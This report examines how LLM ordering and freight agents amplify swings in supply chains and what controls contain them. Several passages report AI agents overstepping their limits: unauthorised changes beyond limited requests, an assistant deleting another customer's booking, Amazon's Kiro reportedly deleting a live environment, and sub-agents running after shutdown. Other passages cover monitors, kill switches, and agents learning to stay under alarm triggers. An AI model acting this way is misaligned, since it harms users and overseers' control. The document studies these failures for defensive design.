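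With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. The retailer's variance is 2σ² and the factory's is at least 56σ², or 28 times as much. If λ is close to zero, so that companies hardly react to the latest order, Γ is close to 1, but the factory's variance is still about four times the retailer's because every company adds its own randomness. The model allows negative orders and assumes the companies' random errors are independent. Four copies of one language model may well make similar errors, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

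### Votes, spending limits and training

Long and colleagues then tried to make the agents steadier. Their simplest method, drawing 10 or 100 answers for each order and using the most common one, did not noticeably reduce the differences between runs. Under the formula, a smaller σ² would reduce every company's variance in proportion, so the formula doesn't explain the failure. A likelier reason is that voting gives consistent results only when one answer is clearly the most common. If a model's answers split almost evenly between ordering nothing and ordering 40 cases, the most common answer can change from run to run, even with 100 answers. The researchers add that the answers share faults, such as overreacting to a backlog.

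A spending limit worked much better. It capped each agent's total spending at a level based on twice the total customer demand, so an agent that ran out of stock couldn't send its supplier an enormous order, whatever its reasoning. In the 20-week games, the limit cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. But the experimenters knew in advance how much customers would buy. A real company would have to estimate this, and a limit that was too low would block justified orders during a real shortage.

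Further training was the most effective method. The small Qwen model played many simulated games with varied demand, and the training made decisions more likely if they had led to lower costs than the same company's decisions in parallel games. All four agents used and updated one shared model, though each saw only its own company's figures when it played. The table shows the 25-week results. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average.

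| Agents | Average cost | Coefficient of variation | Highest cost in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B with spending limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Qwen-3 4B after shared training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each company on that company's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. They attribute this to the loss of a shared objective. However, the best version of the shared training also scored each decision by the company's own later costs, so the important difference may be that one model learned from all four positions and developed compatible behavior in each. Independent companies would find that hard to copy, because they would have to pool their records or agree on a common model. Each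 would more naturally train its own agent on its own costs, as in the version that did worse than no training.

### A small test with a large spread

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three newer small models in a similar chain of retailer, distributor, factory and supplier. Customers wanted about 12 units per period, give or take three, and each game lasted 12 periods. In half the games, a fire stopped the supplier's production for three periods. The study measured the bullwhip ratio, which is the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand.

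On average, the ratio was between 7 and 25 at the retailer and between 13 and 179 at the supplier. A program that ordered exactly what its customer had ordered kept the ratio at about 1, except at the supplier during the fire. A textbook rule orders enough to bring stock, including goods on their way, up to a target based on recent orders. Without a fire, its ratio was about 6 at the retailer and 41 at the supplier. Large swings therefore also occur without language models, though DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a higher ratio than the textbook rule at every company.

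The agents caused the swings mostly by ordering in batches. One retailer run by GPT-6 Luna ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. Batching would make sense if each order carried a fixed fee, but the game had none. The agents almost always followed the rules. The software blocked only 9 of 864 decisions, nearly all of them orders that a company couldn't pay for.

Amar warns against reading much into the exact ratios, because three random seeds (numbers that fix customer demand so that a game can be repeated) were too few. When GPT-6 Luna replayed games with the same seeds, the supplier's ratio in one game rose from 8.0 to 134.2. The fire seemed to make the factory's swings about six times larger in one round of games but made almost no difference in the other. Both models that played twice amplified demand at every company in both rounds, which is a more reliable finding.

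In the first round, a hidden error also made the software record an order of zero when a model gave no usable answer, for instance because it had used up its allowed output on reasoning. This happened in 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions. The supplier then reacted as if customers had stopped buying. A real ordering system with the same default would pass a technical fault up the supply chain as a fall in demand, and the supplier couldn't tell the difference from its records.

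### A typhoon warning that raised costs

Larger and newer models can place much steadier orders. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) tested two models from Anthropic and two from OpenAI in a supply chain of retailer, wholesaler, importer and overseas factory. In normal weather, average bullwhip ratios were below 1 at every company, meaning that orders varied less than demand.

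The results differ from those in MANGO Arena partly because the games differ. Daily demand in the typhoon study ranged from zero to eight units around an average of four, so companies had a lot of variation to smooth out. In MANGO Arena, demand varied so little that even modest batches produced a high ratio. The agents in the typhoon study also knew the probability of each demand level.

The researchers then added a storm that might close the importer's port for three days. On day 11, all four companies received a warning of a 50% chance of closure. On day 15, an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%, and these probabilities were correct. The table compares the agents with an ordering rule that raised the importer's target stock by the expected shortage. The extra orders are those the whole chain placed between days 11 and 15 in cases where the update raised the chance of closure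 to 70%.

| Who placed the orders | Cost in normal weather | Extra units ordered | Effect of the warning on expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering rule | 593 | 14.0 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 12.5 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 25.7 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 46.8 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 33.1 | +169 |

The increases for the two OpenAI models could be due to chance, since there were only ten sequences of customer demand. The two Anthropic models did worse with the warning than without it on all ten sequences. Even when the port did close, the warning didn't lower the average cost of any agent-run chain.

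The ordering rule shows why a correct warning can do harm. In 1,000 simulations, the average cost fell by about 6 when only the importer held a reserve, equal to half the expected shortage. It rose by about 63 when all four companies raised their targets by the full expected shortage. The retailer and wholesaler drew goods away from the importer just before its supply stopped, and storage costs rose across the chain. Each company had a good reason to prepare, but only the importer's preparation helped. Most of the agents made the same mistake, although every prompt explained where the port was.

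The Sonnet chain lost the most, mainly for this reason. Its wholesaler ordered more before and during the closure, so the importer's backlog roughly tripled in the cases where the update correctly pointed to a closure. Its agents also gave little weight to goods already on order. Joo and colleagues estimate that it was at most 27% of the weight they gave to stock on hand, compared with 34% for people in an earlier experiment and 47% to 90% for the other three models. The number of extra units matters less than who orders them and when. The Opus chain ordered more than the Sonnet chain in the days after the warning, but it placed more of it early enough to arrive before the closure and lost about a third as much.

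### Orders, popularity counts and messages

In these games, one agent affects the next mainly through its orders. The supplier can't dismiss an order as a mistaken opinion, because it has to fill the order or fall behind. Agents can also influence each other without exchanging goods, when they see what others choose.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, studied this with 48 newly generated songs. Each agent saw all the titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups, agents also saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song, and in others the titles were also sorted by that number. The experiment used 13 models and more than 168,000 agents, in up to 17 separate groups per model. It followed the design of Music Lab, a well-known 2006 study of human listeners.

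Different groups of agents using the same model agreed closely on which songs were good when they couldn't see the counts, but ended up with different favourites when they could. The first 30 agents' choices then usually predicted the later ranking better than the songs' independent appeal did. The researchers measured how far each ranking moved from independent judgement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of shares. If two songs would tie without counts, a 60–40 split gives a divergence of 0.02 and a 90–10 split gives 0.37. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human figure when only the counts were shown, and four times when the titles were also sorted.

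In 15 of the 16 human groups, popularity matched independent appeal better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The agent groups showed no consistent improvement. Models with higher scores on general tests herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. But the comparison is rough, because the people in Music Lab listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics. Each agent group also consisted of copies of one model, which may agree with each other more readily than a mix of models would.

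A designer can hide a popularity count, which is a summary of what others did, but a supplier has to see an order to fill it. Fact-checking can stop false messages like those that spread between agents in *From Spark to Fire*, but checking an order for 40 cases only confirms that the customer wants 40 cases.

Accurate messages don't reliably prevent swings in a chain of orders either. In Amar's games, the agents used most of their posts on a public message board to share their orders, stock and forecasts. Swings in demand still grew large, because announcing a batch of 24 units doesn't make the order any smaller. The typhoon warning was also accurate, and the harm came from how the agents responded to it. A company that monitored only its agents' messages to each other would have found little to correct in either experiment.

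### Average costs and the worst runs

Long and colleagues conclude that agents can beat people on average but remain unreliable because of their worst runs. Their own figures for the student teams complicate both claims, because a few teams with very high costs raised the student average. In the 20-week game, GPT-5 mini's average cost of 2,142 was a third below the students' average, but seven of the 12 teams had lower costs than GPT-5 mini. The small Qwen model's lead is much more secure, as only one team had a cost below its 728 and none had a cost below the best set-up's 652.

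The worst student teams also had higher costs than the worst agent runs. Seven teams played for 25 weeks, and three of them had higher costs than the worst of the 90 untrained runs by GPT-5 mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen. One of these teams had a cost of 79,878.5, and a team in the 20-week game had a cost of 208,920. The researchers left both out of the averages as anomalies. If they had also left out the agents' worst runs, the agents would have looked steadier too.

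The students' results, however, varied because the teams consisted of different people, some of whom understood the game better, while the agents' results varied even with the same model, instructions and demand. A company that finds a good planner can keep that person, but a good run by an agent is weaker evidence about the next one. No human team played 30 identical games, so it is unknown how much one team's results would vary. The claim that agents are less predictable than people is therefore unproven, at least for ordering goods.

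Companies can also use a formula instead of an agent. In the typhoon study, a fixed ordering rule cost less in normal weather than any of the four models, and it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. In MANGO Arena, the scripted rules earned the chain more than the agents did in five of six comparisons. Agents are more useful when the information arrives in words or the situation is new, but they also have the least practice in those cases. A company could let the formula place routine orders and the agent propose exceptions, although none of these studies tested that arrangement.

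How much the worst runs matter depends on how much loss a company can absorb. A firm with many small, unrelated chains can tolerate a few bad runs if the average is good. A firm whose only factory is at the far end of one chain gets the widest swings and has no other chains to offset them. Its managers may also have no control over the agents whose decisions trigger those swings, because the agents belong to its customers.

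## Why limits on actions do not fully limit consequences

A company can't control its customers' agents, but it can set limits on its own, such as capping what they spend, restricting which records they may change, or requiring a person to approve certain actions. These limits apply to what an agent does, but any loss that follows also depends on how other systems respond.

### A cap of $1,000

Suppose the freight agent may spend up to $1,000 on any one action. Trucks are scarce on Wednesday, so it pays a $900 fee to collect six containers on Thursday instead, which saves $1,600 in trucking rates. But the terminal charges $1,200 for another day's storage, the warehouse cancels a shift at short notice and owes its crew $1,056, and a retailer deducts $4,500 for a late order. The agent had no access to the records that would have shown these costs. They total $6,756, more than seven times the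 fee, and would have been the same if the fee had been $80.

Permitted actions can also add up. Fifty payments of $900 are each within the cap but total $45,000. Adding a daily limit of $10,000 would stop the agent after eleven payments, but it wouldn't stop fifty rebookings at $60 each, which total only $3,000 in fees. If each rebooking takes a load away from the Los Angeles trucking contract, the 15 spare loads cover the first 15 rebookings, and the other 35 incur $5,250 in penalties.

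If K is the cap and n is the number of actions, then

total loss ≤ n × K + losses from other systems' reactions

The cap limits only the first term. It would also limit the second if reactions were always proportional to the amount spent, but many depend on a threshold, such as a retailer's 90% target for on-time delivery. A small action near the threshold can therefore cost more than a large one far from it. The original Houston rebooking saved money, so a spending cap would not have applied to it.

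Limits still prevent some large losses. An agent that can spend only $1,000 at a time can't sign a million-dollar contract, and an agent that can only read records can't trigger a rule by changing one.

### Narrow permissions and rate limits

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites Progent, a program that checks each tool call against a policy and grants only the privileges the call needs.

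Limiting an agent's actions can prevent direct interference with other people's records. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government intelligence and cyber-security agency, discussed an assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system. It booked classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it couldn't undo the removal. If the system had let users change only their own entries, the agent could not have removed the other customer.

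Permissions limit consequences less well when the agent is allowed to make the first change in a cascade. An agent that can edit a delivery date can, in effect, trigger every rule attached to that date, and those rules often run with broader permissions than the agent has.

Permissions may also cover more than the user asked for. A request to move one meeting doesn't authorise an agent to cancel the whole series, but the same calendar tool may let it do both. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, models made unauthorised changes in 11.0% of runs on tasks that tempted them to exceed a limited request. The rate was 6.5% on tasks where a change could spread, such as by sending new invitations to outside partners. Across all tasks, the rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both completed most of their tasks. A company can therefore reduce unauthorised changes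 by choosing a different model, as well as by tightening permissions.

A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent can take in a given time. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting how many sub-agents (helpers that an agent starts) can run at once and how often they can call other software. These limits reduce the damage if sub-agents keep running after someone shuts down the agent that started them. Spending limits can also prevent extreme orders, as they did in the Beer Game.

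An agent with a daily limit on calls may reach it halfway through a job. If it has rebooked a ship and can't make another call until the next day, it can't tell the customs broker the new bill number. Designers can reduce this risk by reserving enough calls to finish or cancel any job the agent starts.

### Human approval above a threshold

A company can require a person to approve actions that are expensive or hard to reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

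Experiments support this advice. *Task Success Is Not Enough* included requests that could refer to several different emails, meetings or tickets. Despite instructions to ask for clarification in such cases, the models made a change without asking in 38.8% of these runs. *Small agents should know what their tools do* reports that none of its trained models learned to ask when a request named an ambiguous contact.

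Approval works best when the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't. A transport manager who saw only the records the freight agent had would probably have approved the Houston booking.

Reviewers also have limited time. If an agent makes 300 decisions a day and each review takes three minutes, reviewing them all takes 15 hours. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated requests lead to decision fatigue, and that people grow too trusting of automated outputs and may lose the skills to check them. They suggest capping each reviewer's workload and planting known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. If the workload becomes too high, the company should slow the agents down or add reviewers.

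Suppose six of the 300 decisions made each day are harmful. A tired reviewer who checks all 300 and notices one harmful decision in five would stop 1.2 a day on average. If software instead selects the 30 decisions it rates riskiest, and these include four of the harmful ones, a careful reviewer who notices three in four would stop three. This works only if the software can recognise risk, and a sensible decision that harms another department may look routine.

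### Staged release

In a staged release, a company first gives the agent a few simple tasks and limited access, then expands both if the results are good. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends reducing the agent's access after failures. Reid and colleagues suggest starting in a sandbox, a test environment separated from real operations, with few agents and few permitted actions.

A trial catches faults that appear quickly and often, but it is less likely to catch losses that appear only after the agent has used up slack. In the example of fifty rebookings, a trial of fifteen would have shown no contract penalty. A four-week trial would also have ended before the retailer made its deduction and the trucking firm calculated the shortfall. To detect these effects, a trial must last longer than the slowest important reaction and include enough decisions to use up the slack. A company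 could shorten the trial by simulating the quarter-end bill, but only if someone already knew the contract terms.

### How much harm happens before anyone stops it

Monitoring and automatic stops limit harm by shortening the time between a bad decision and a response. A simple relation is

exposure = harmful actions per day × days needed to detect and stop them

The expected loss is exposure multiplied by the average loss per harmful action. Suppose 2% of an agent's decisions are harmful and each harmful decision costs $2,570, the net loss in the freight example without slack.

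| Time to detect and stop | Harmful actions at 300 decisions a day | Loss at 300 decisions a day | Loss at 30 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.25 | about $640 | about $64 |
| 1 day | 6 | $15,420 | $1,542 |
| 22 days | 132 | $339,240 | $33,924 |
| 90 days | 540 | $1,387,800 | $138,780 |

Making a tenth as many decisions reduces the loss as much as detecting the problem ten times sooner. But it also reduces the savings, so faster detection is better if it costs less than the savings that would be lost.

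The relation assumes that the rate of harm and the average loss stay constant, but losses may grow as slack runs out. Stopping the agent also doesn't stop reactions to its earlier decisions. If the company stops the agent on day 22, retailers may still make deductions a month later for some of the 132 harmful bookings.

Audit logs can shorten the search for the cause, and in *World of Workflows* they also helped agents avoid some violations. But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that logs from long agent runs can be huge and repetitive, which makes important events hard to find. They recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them. Even a perfect log covers only the systems its owner can record. To detect the freight losses, the company would also need to monitor warehouse overtime, late orders and contract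 volumes.

### Early detection of failing runs

*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that reads a group of agents' work step by step and can raise an alarm before the run ends. It looks for the earliest step where a correction could have prevented failure. The researchers trained a small language model on about 2,300 successful and failed runs in mathematics, programming and general tasks such as web research. Some failures occurred naturally, and the researchers created others by inserting errors into successful runs.

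On runs held back from training, the monitor raised false alarms in 2.4% of successful runs and identified the exact faulty step in 59.5% of failed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest commercial model tested, identified that step in 54.0% of failed runs but raised false alarms in 43.2% of successful ones. If six of 300 daily runs fail, the smaller monitor would raise about seven false alarms a day and locate the faulty step in three or four of the failed runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would locate about as many but raise 127 false alarms.

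Those rates may not hold in a company's software. The monitor's combined score for finding the right step was 77 out of 100 on mathematics and 79 on programming, but 49 on general tasks. On a separate set of failed runs from other agent systems, it found the right step in 57.7% of cases, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1, the next best. This suggests that its skill transfers to some extent, though all these tests used research tasks.

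The larger limitation is how Zhang and colleagues define failure. They treat a run as safe if it completes its own task and contains no step whose correction would have changed the outcome. By that standard, the freight agent's booking was safe because it secured cheaper transport within the permitted delay. A monitor meant to detect cascades would need training examples labelled by what happened to the warehouse, the retailer and the other parties.

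### Automatic stops

An automatic stop pauses an agent or reduces its access when a measure crosses a limit, such as twenty changed delivery dates in an hour. Stock exchanges halt trading for a similar purpose. Reid and colleagues suggest a graduated response that slows activity before pausing it. They also recommend hiding the trigger conditions from participating organisations so their agents can't learn to stay just below the limits.

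Stopping an agent works well if the harm comes from repeated actions. It does less after a single action has started a chain, because the other systems keep reacting. The stop must also reach any sub-agents.

Stopping can also cause harm. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people, but storage charges on containers at a terminal keep accumulating during the wait, so someone must be ready to take over. Reid and colleagues add that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted a shared system and interrupted other companies' business.

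### Why undoing an action is another action

A database can roll back an unfinished transaction as though it had never happened. This doesn't work across several companies, because each saves its own changes separately. Software designers instead use compensating transactions, new actions that offset earlier ones. Suppose an agent books a truck and reserves a loading dock but then can't amend the customs filing. The software can work backwards, releasing the dock and then cancelling the truck.

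Undoing completed steps with compensating transactions prevents a failed job from leaving unwanted bookings behind. But other systems can react to a compensating transaction just as they reacted to the original action. For example, moving the Chicago crew's posted shift back to Tuesday would probably cost the warehouse another $264.

Restoring a record may also leave the original consequences in place:

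- After a warehouse cancels a shift, workers may make other plans. The warehouse can restore the shift in its software, but the workers can decline the late change, and it may still owe them for the cancelled hours.
- A company can correct a customs filing, but the authority has already received the first version and may have acted on it. A correction doesn't automatically cancel a claim for damages.
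- When a customer accepts a price, the seller usually can't change it alone. In the freight example, the shop could refund a dollar on each of the 540 units it sold at the higher price. It couldn't easily find the people who would have bought the other 60.

An action is reversible only if someone can undo its consequences with an acceptable amount of money and effort, and the amount needed often rises with time. Someone can cancel the Houston booking before the containers are loaded, perhaps for a fee. After the ship leaves, changing the booking record won't bring the containers to Los Angeles.

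Reid and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agreements between organisations. After an agent commits to a purchase, the seller may ship goods or hire subcontractors. To reverse the purchase, the buyer then needs the seller's cooperation or a dispute process, both of which work at human speed. Reid and colleagues recommend clearance periods, during which either side can cancel before a transaction takes effect. This helps only if the trigger rules also wait for the clearance period to end. If the warehouse changes its roster as soon as a provisional booking appears, the cascade begins while the booking can still be cancelled.

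An Australian government standard, *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, calls for kill switches, rollback and a return to the last known safe state. These measures can restore an agent and its tools, but they can't return workers, customers and other companies to their earlier positions.

### Penalties for side effects

Another approach is to give the agent a reason to avoid side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) suggested penalising an agent for its impact. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains that the penalty measures how far the agent's behaviour makes the future differ from what it would have been had the agent done nothing.

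Deciding which differences matter is difficult. Moving a chair and breaking a vase both change a room, but only moving the chair is easy to reverse. Krakovna and colleagues later proposed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been under a baseline such as inaction. This measure penalises breaking the vase because no later action can restore it.

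Attainable utility preservation, introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), measures how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Designers choose several auxiliary goals, which the agent doesn't actually pursue. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(a) is the value the agent could still achieve if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent chooses the action with the highest score:

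score(a) = R(a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(a₀)

Here R is the reward for the assigned task, a₀ is the baseline action (usually doing nothing), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sums cover all the auxiliary goals. The penalty applies to both gains and losses in the agent's abilities because the formula uses absolute differences.

Suppose the freight agent can leave the Los Angeles booking unchanged, make a firm Houston booking, or pay slightly more for a Houston booking that it can cancel. Let Q₁ measure its ability to deliver on the original date, and let Q₂ measure its ability to meet the Los Angeles trucking contract. The numbers are illustrative.

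| Action | R | Q₁ | Q₂ | Penalty before multiplying by λ | Score at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Los Angeles booking | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm Houston booking | 9 | 2 | 6 | (8 + 4) / 20 = 0.6 | 6 |
| Cancellable Houston booking | 8 | 9 | 9 | (1 + 1) / 20 = 0.1 | 7.5 |

With no penalty, the agent chooses the firm booking. At any λ between 2 and 80, it chooses the cancellable one. Above 80, it does nothing, even though the cancellable booking would save money and keep most options open.

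The auxiliary goals don't have to describe every possible harm. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that agents avoided side effects even when their auxiliary goals were random. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, found that a single random goal could be enough in larger simulated environments. They argue that designers can't realistically list and penalise every bad effect of an action.

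### Baselines and delayed effects

The choice of baseline can change what the agent does. If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, the penalty includes changes that other people made. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may have a reason to undo its own success. For example, an agent that prevents a stock shortage could reduce the penalty by letting the shortage happen later. If the agent compares each new action with doing nothing from that moment, the effects of its earlier actions become part of the baseline, so after a rebooking it has no special reason to warn the warehouse.

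Delayed effects are also hard to penalize, because many learning methods discount future rewards so that later ones count less. With a discount factor of 0.9 a day, a $4,500 deduction 60 days away counts as only about $8. With a factor of 0.99, it counts as about $2,460. A higher factor helps, but if the agent's model doesn't include the retailer's rule, the agent can't predict the deduction or calculate the right penalty at any discount rate. Impact penalties therefore correct part of what the agent's goal leaves out, but they don't supply the information it needs to predict such effects.

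Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, identify three further limits of the original method. It requires the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, gives no principled way to choose λ, and doesn't guarantee how often harm will occur. Their version for language-model agents replaces the Q values with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models or simple checks. After each action, the system updates λ:

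new λ = old λ + η × (observed loss − target loss rate)

The step size η controls how quickly λ changes. With a target of 5%, a step size of 1 and a loss of 0 or 1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.95, while a harmless one lowers it by 0.05. The penalty therefore stays level when one action in twenty is harmful. In text-based games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations, and their frequency closely matched the targets.

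The guarantee depends on having a sufficiently safe fallback action and on observing losses. If the retailer's deduction arrives two months later, the freight agent will make about 18,000 more decisions before the system can adjust λ. Overman and Bayati's method is better at choosing λ than at handling delayed harm.

Other recent work on language-model agents uses separate checks. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes ToolEmu, which uses a language model to imitate tools so that developers can test risky actions safely, and POLAR, which blocks tool calls that are hard to reverse. Such a block could stop an agent from deleting a file, but recognising that a date change will leave a warehouse without its crew requires information about the warehouse.

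### What official guidance recommends

The US cyber-security agency CISA and its partners released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on May 1 (CISA, 2026). The report by Reid and colleagues followed in August. The two documents recommend many of the same controls but emphasise different problems.

| Control | Reid and colleagues | Australian Signals Directorate and partners |
|---|---|---|
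| Permissions | Narrow them each time one agent delegates to another, and recheck before privileged actions | Grant the minimum access and verify identity and authority for each request |
| Approval | Match it to risk and measure reviewers' capacity | Require it for high-impact actions, with thresholds set by people |
| Testing and release | Test whole groups of agents, jointly with other organisations where possible | Begin with low-risk tasks and expand autonomy in stages |
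| Stops | Include sub-agents and use shared circuit breakers across organisations | Use safe defaults, rate limits and automatic restrictions |
| Undo | Add clearance periods and agreed dispute procedures | Keep earlier versions and return to known-good behaviour |

The agencies are more restrictive. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and should prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. Reid and colleagues explain more clearly which controls a company can apply alone and which need agreement from others. That distinction is more useful for the freight case, where most of the reactions happened outside the company.

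The documents also differ on using agents to check each other. The agencies recommend approval by several agents for moderate-risk actions, and human approval as well when the stakes are high. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. A second agent may therefore add less protection than a company expects, especially if both agents see the same incomplete records.

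Two of the agencies' less prominent recommendations fit cascades particularly well. The first is that developers use only components whose risks they understand, including the risks of outside processes the components may trigger. The second is to use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe interactions between parts that may each work correctly. Either could reveal a dangerous trigger rule before an agent sets it off. But neither document estimates how much loss its controls would prevent, so a company still has to decide which controls are worth the cost.

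### What the limits cost

Suppose the freight agent finds 100 offers that might save money. Ninety would gain the company $8,900 each, and ten would lose it $2,570 each. Booking all of them would gain $775,300. Suppose instead that a human must approve each booking, and that 20% of both the good and the harmful offers expire during the wait. Reviewers stop half of the remaining harmful bookings and none of the good ones. The company would then make 72 good bookings and four harmful ones, and gain $630,520. Approval would cost it almost $145,000, not counting the reviewers' pay.

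With these assumptions, approval becomes worthwhile when each harmful booking costs more than $26,700. If tired reviewers stop only one harmful booking in ten, that threshold rises to about $57,200. Approval therefore makes more sense for rare decisions that could cause severe losses than for every routine booking.

Strict limits also reduce the range of work an agent can do. Reid and colleagues report that many agents never get beyond experiments because risk assessors won't approve a system whose possible actions they can't list. Restricting the agent to a narrow procedure can solve this, but removes some of the flexibility that made it useful. The right limit may also depend on the agent's position in a supply chain. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) found that in a simulated Beer Game, greater autonomy helped companies nearer the factory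 and harmed those nearer the customer, although the overall link between autonomy and cost was weak.

Companies can sometimes limit the reaction to an agent's action more cheaply than the action itself. A warehouse could wait an hour before acting on a new arrival date, to give the agent time to correct a mistake. A trucking contract could cap the total payment for missed loads at $500, even after fifty rebookings. Such changes also protect against human mistakes, but the other company must agree to them and may want a higher price.

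## How the cause is traced and who bears the loss

When a cascade gets past a company's limits, somebody loses money and wants to know who caused it. The agent is often one cause, but other people's rules and decisions may have been just as necessary to the loss.

### Three causes of one stopped production line

Suppose a supplier has promised a factory a machine part by Tuesday. The supplier's freight agent moves the delivery from Monday to Tuesday, which saves $400 and still keeps the promise. The supplier uses an outside warehouse, where a trigger rule then cancels the Monday unloading slot in response and books the next free one, on Thursday. The factory has enough parts to last through Wednesday, so its production line is idle on Thursday, which costs $12,000.

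Lawyers often start with the but-for test, in which they ask whether the loss would have happened without a given event. Without the agent's change, the part would have arrived on Monday. The line would also have kept running if the warehouse had had a Tuesday slot or the factory had held one more day's stock. The agent's change, the lack of a Tuesday slot and the low stock are therefore all causes, but none was enough alone. A one-day delay is harmless if the warehouse unloads on Tuesday, the warehouse's rule has no effect until a date changes, and low stock doesn't matter if deliveries are on time.

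Another test is who could have prevented the loss most cheaply. Suppose the agent makes 50 such changes a year, one of which stops the line, and nobody can tell in advance which one.

| Who | What would prevent the loss | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Forbid the agent to change dates | $20,000 |
| Warehouse | Alert a planner when the next free slot is more than a day away | $600 |
| Factory | Hold one more day's stock | $2,500 |

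Under this test, the warehouse bears the loss even though the agent's change started the chain, because forbidding date changes would cost more than the stoppage itself. The answer also depends on what each party knows. If the factory could share its stock levels with the agent for $100 a year, the agent could refuse the one dangerous change and give up $400. The total of $500 would be less than the cost of the warehouse's alert.

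Some researchers divide the blame instead. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) re-runs steps of an agent's work to see how the outcome changes, and uses Shapley values to divide credit for the outcome among steps that interact. A contributor's Shapley value is the average difference it makes when added, taken over every possible order of adding the contributors. Here the loss occurs only once all three causes are present, and each is the last to be added in a third of the orders, so each is assigned $4,000 of the loss. This split is a fair description of how the causes combined, but it ignores how much each would have cost to remove.

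The but-for test can also fail completely. If snow had also closed the road until Thursday, undoing the agent's change alone would not have saved the line, and neither would clearing the snow alone, so under the test neither one caused the loss.

### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

In February 2026, the Financial Times and Amazon publicly disagreed about what caused an interruption at AWS two months earlier. According to GeekWire, the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter in reporting that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

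Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected".

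The two accounts agree that an AWS service failed in December 2025, that an engineer was using Kiro, and that the permissions were too broad. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that AWS made peer review mandatory only afterwards, and Amazon lists that review among its new safeguards. In its statement, Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't give its length or mention what Kiro did. The company rejects the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the other event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

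If the newspaper's account is accurate, both sides can be right about the cause, because the outage needed both Kiro's decision and the faulty permissions. Amazon's point that a person could have done the same shows that the permissions mattered, but it doesn't rule out Kiro's choice as a cause. Amazon's defence would be stronger if an engineer doing the same job would probably have deleted the environment too, but it has offered no evidence of that. Amazon has the better case on prevention, because correct permissions or a second reviewer would have taken little effort and would have stopped both Kiro and a careless engineer.

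The event was barely a cascade, since one action apparently disabled one service and no report describes another system reacting to it. It is also unclear whether the decision was locally sensible. Deleting and rebuilding a test environment is routine, but doing so to a live one is usually a mistake, and nobody has published what information Kiro had. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) notes Amazon's denial, but it also carries an automatic classification that gives "AI" as the main cause. Anyone who counts AI-caused incidents from such labels would include this one without knowing that the cause is disputed.

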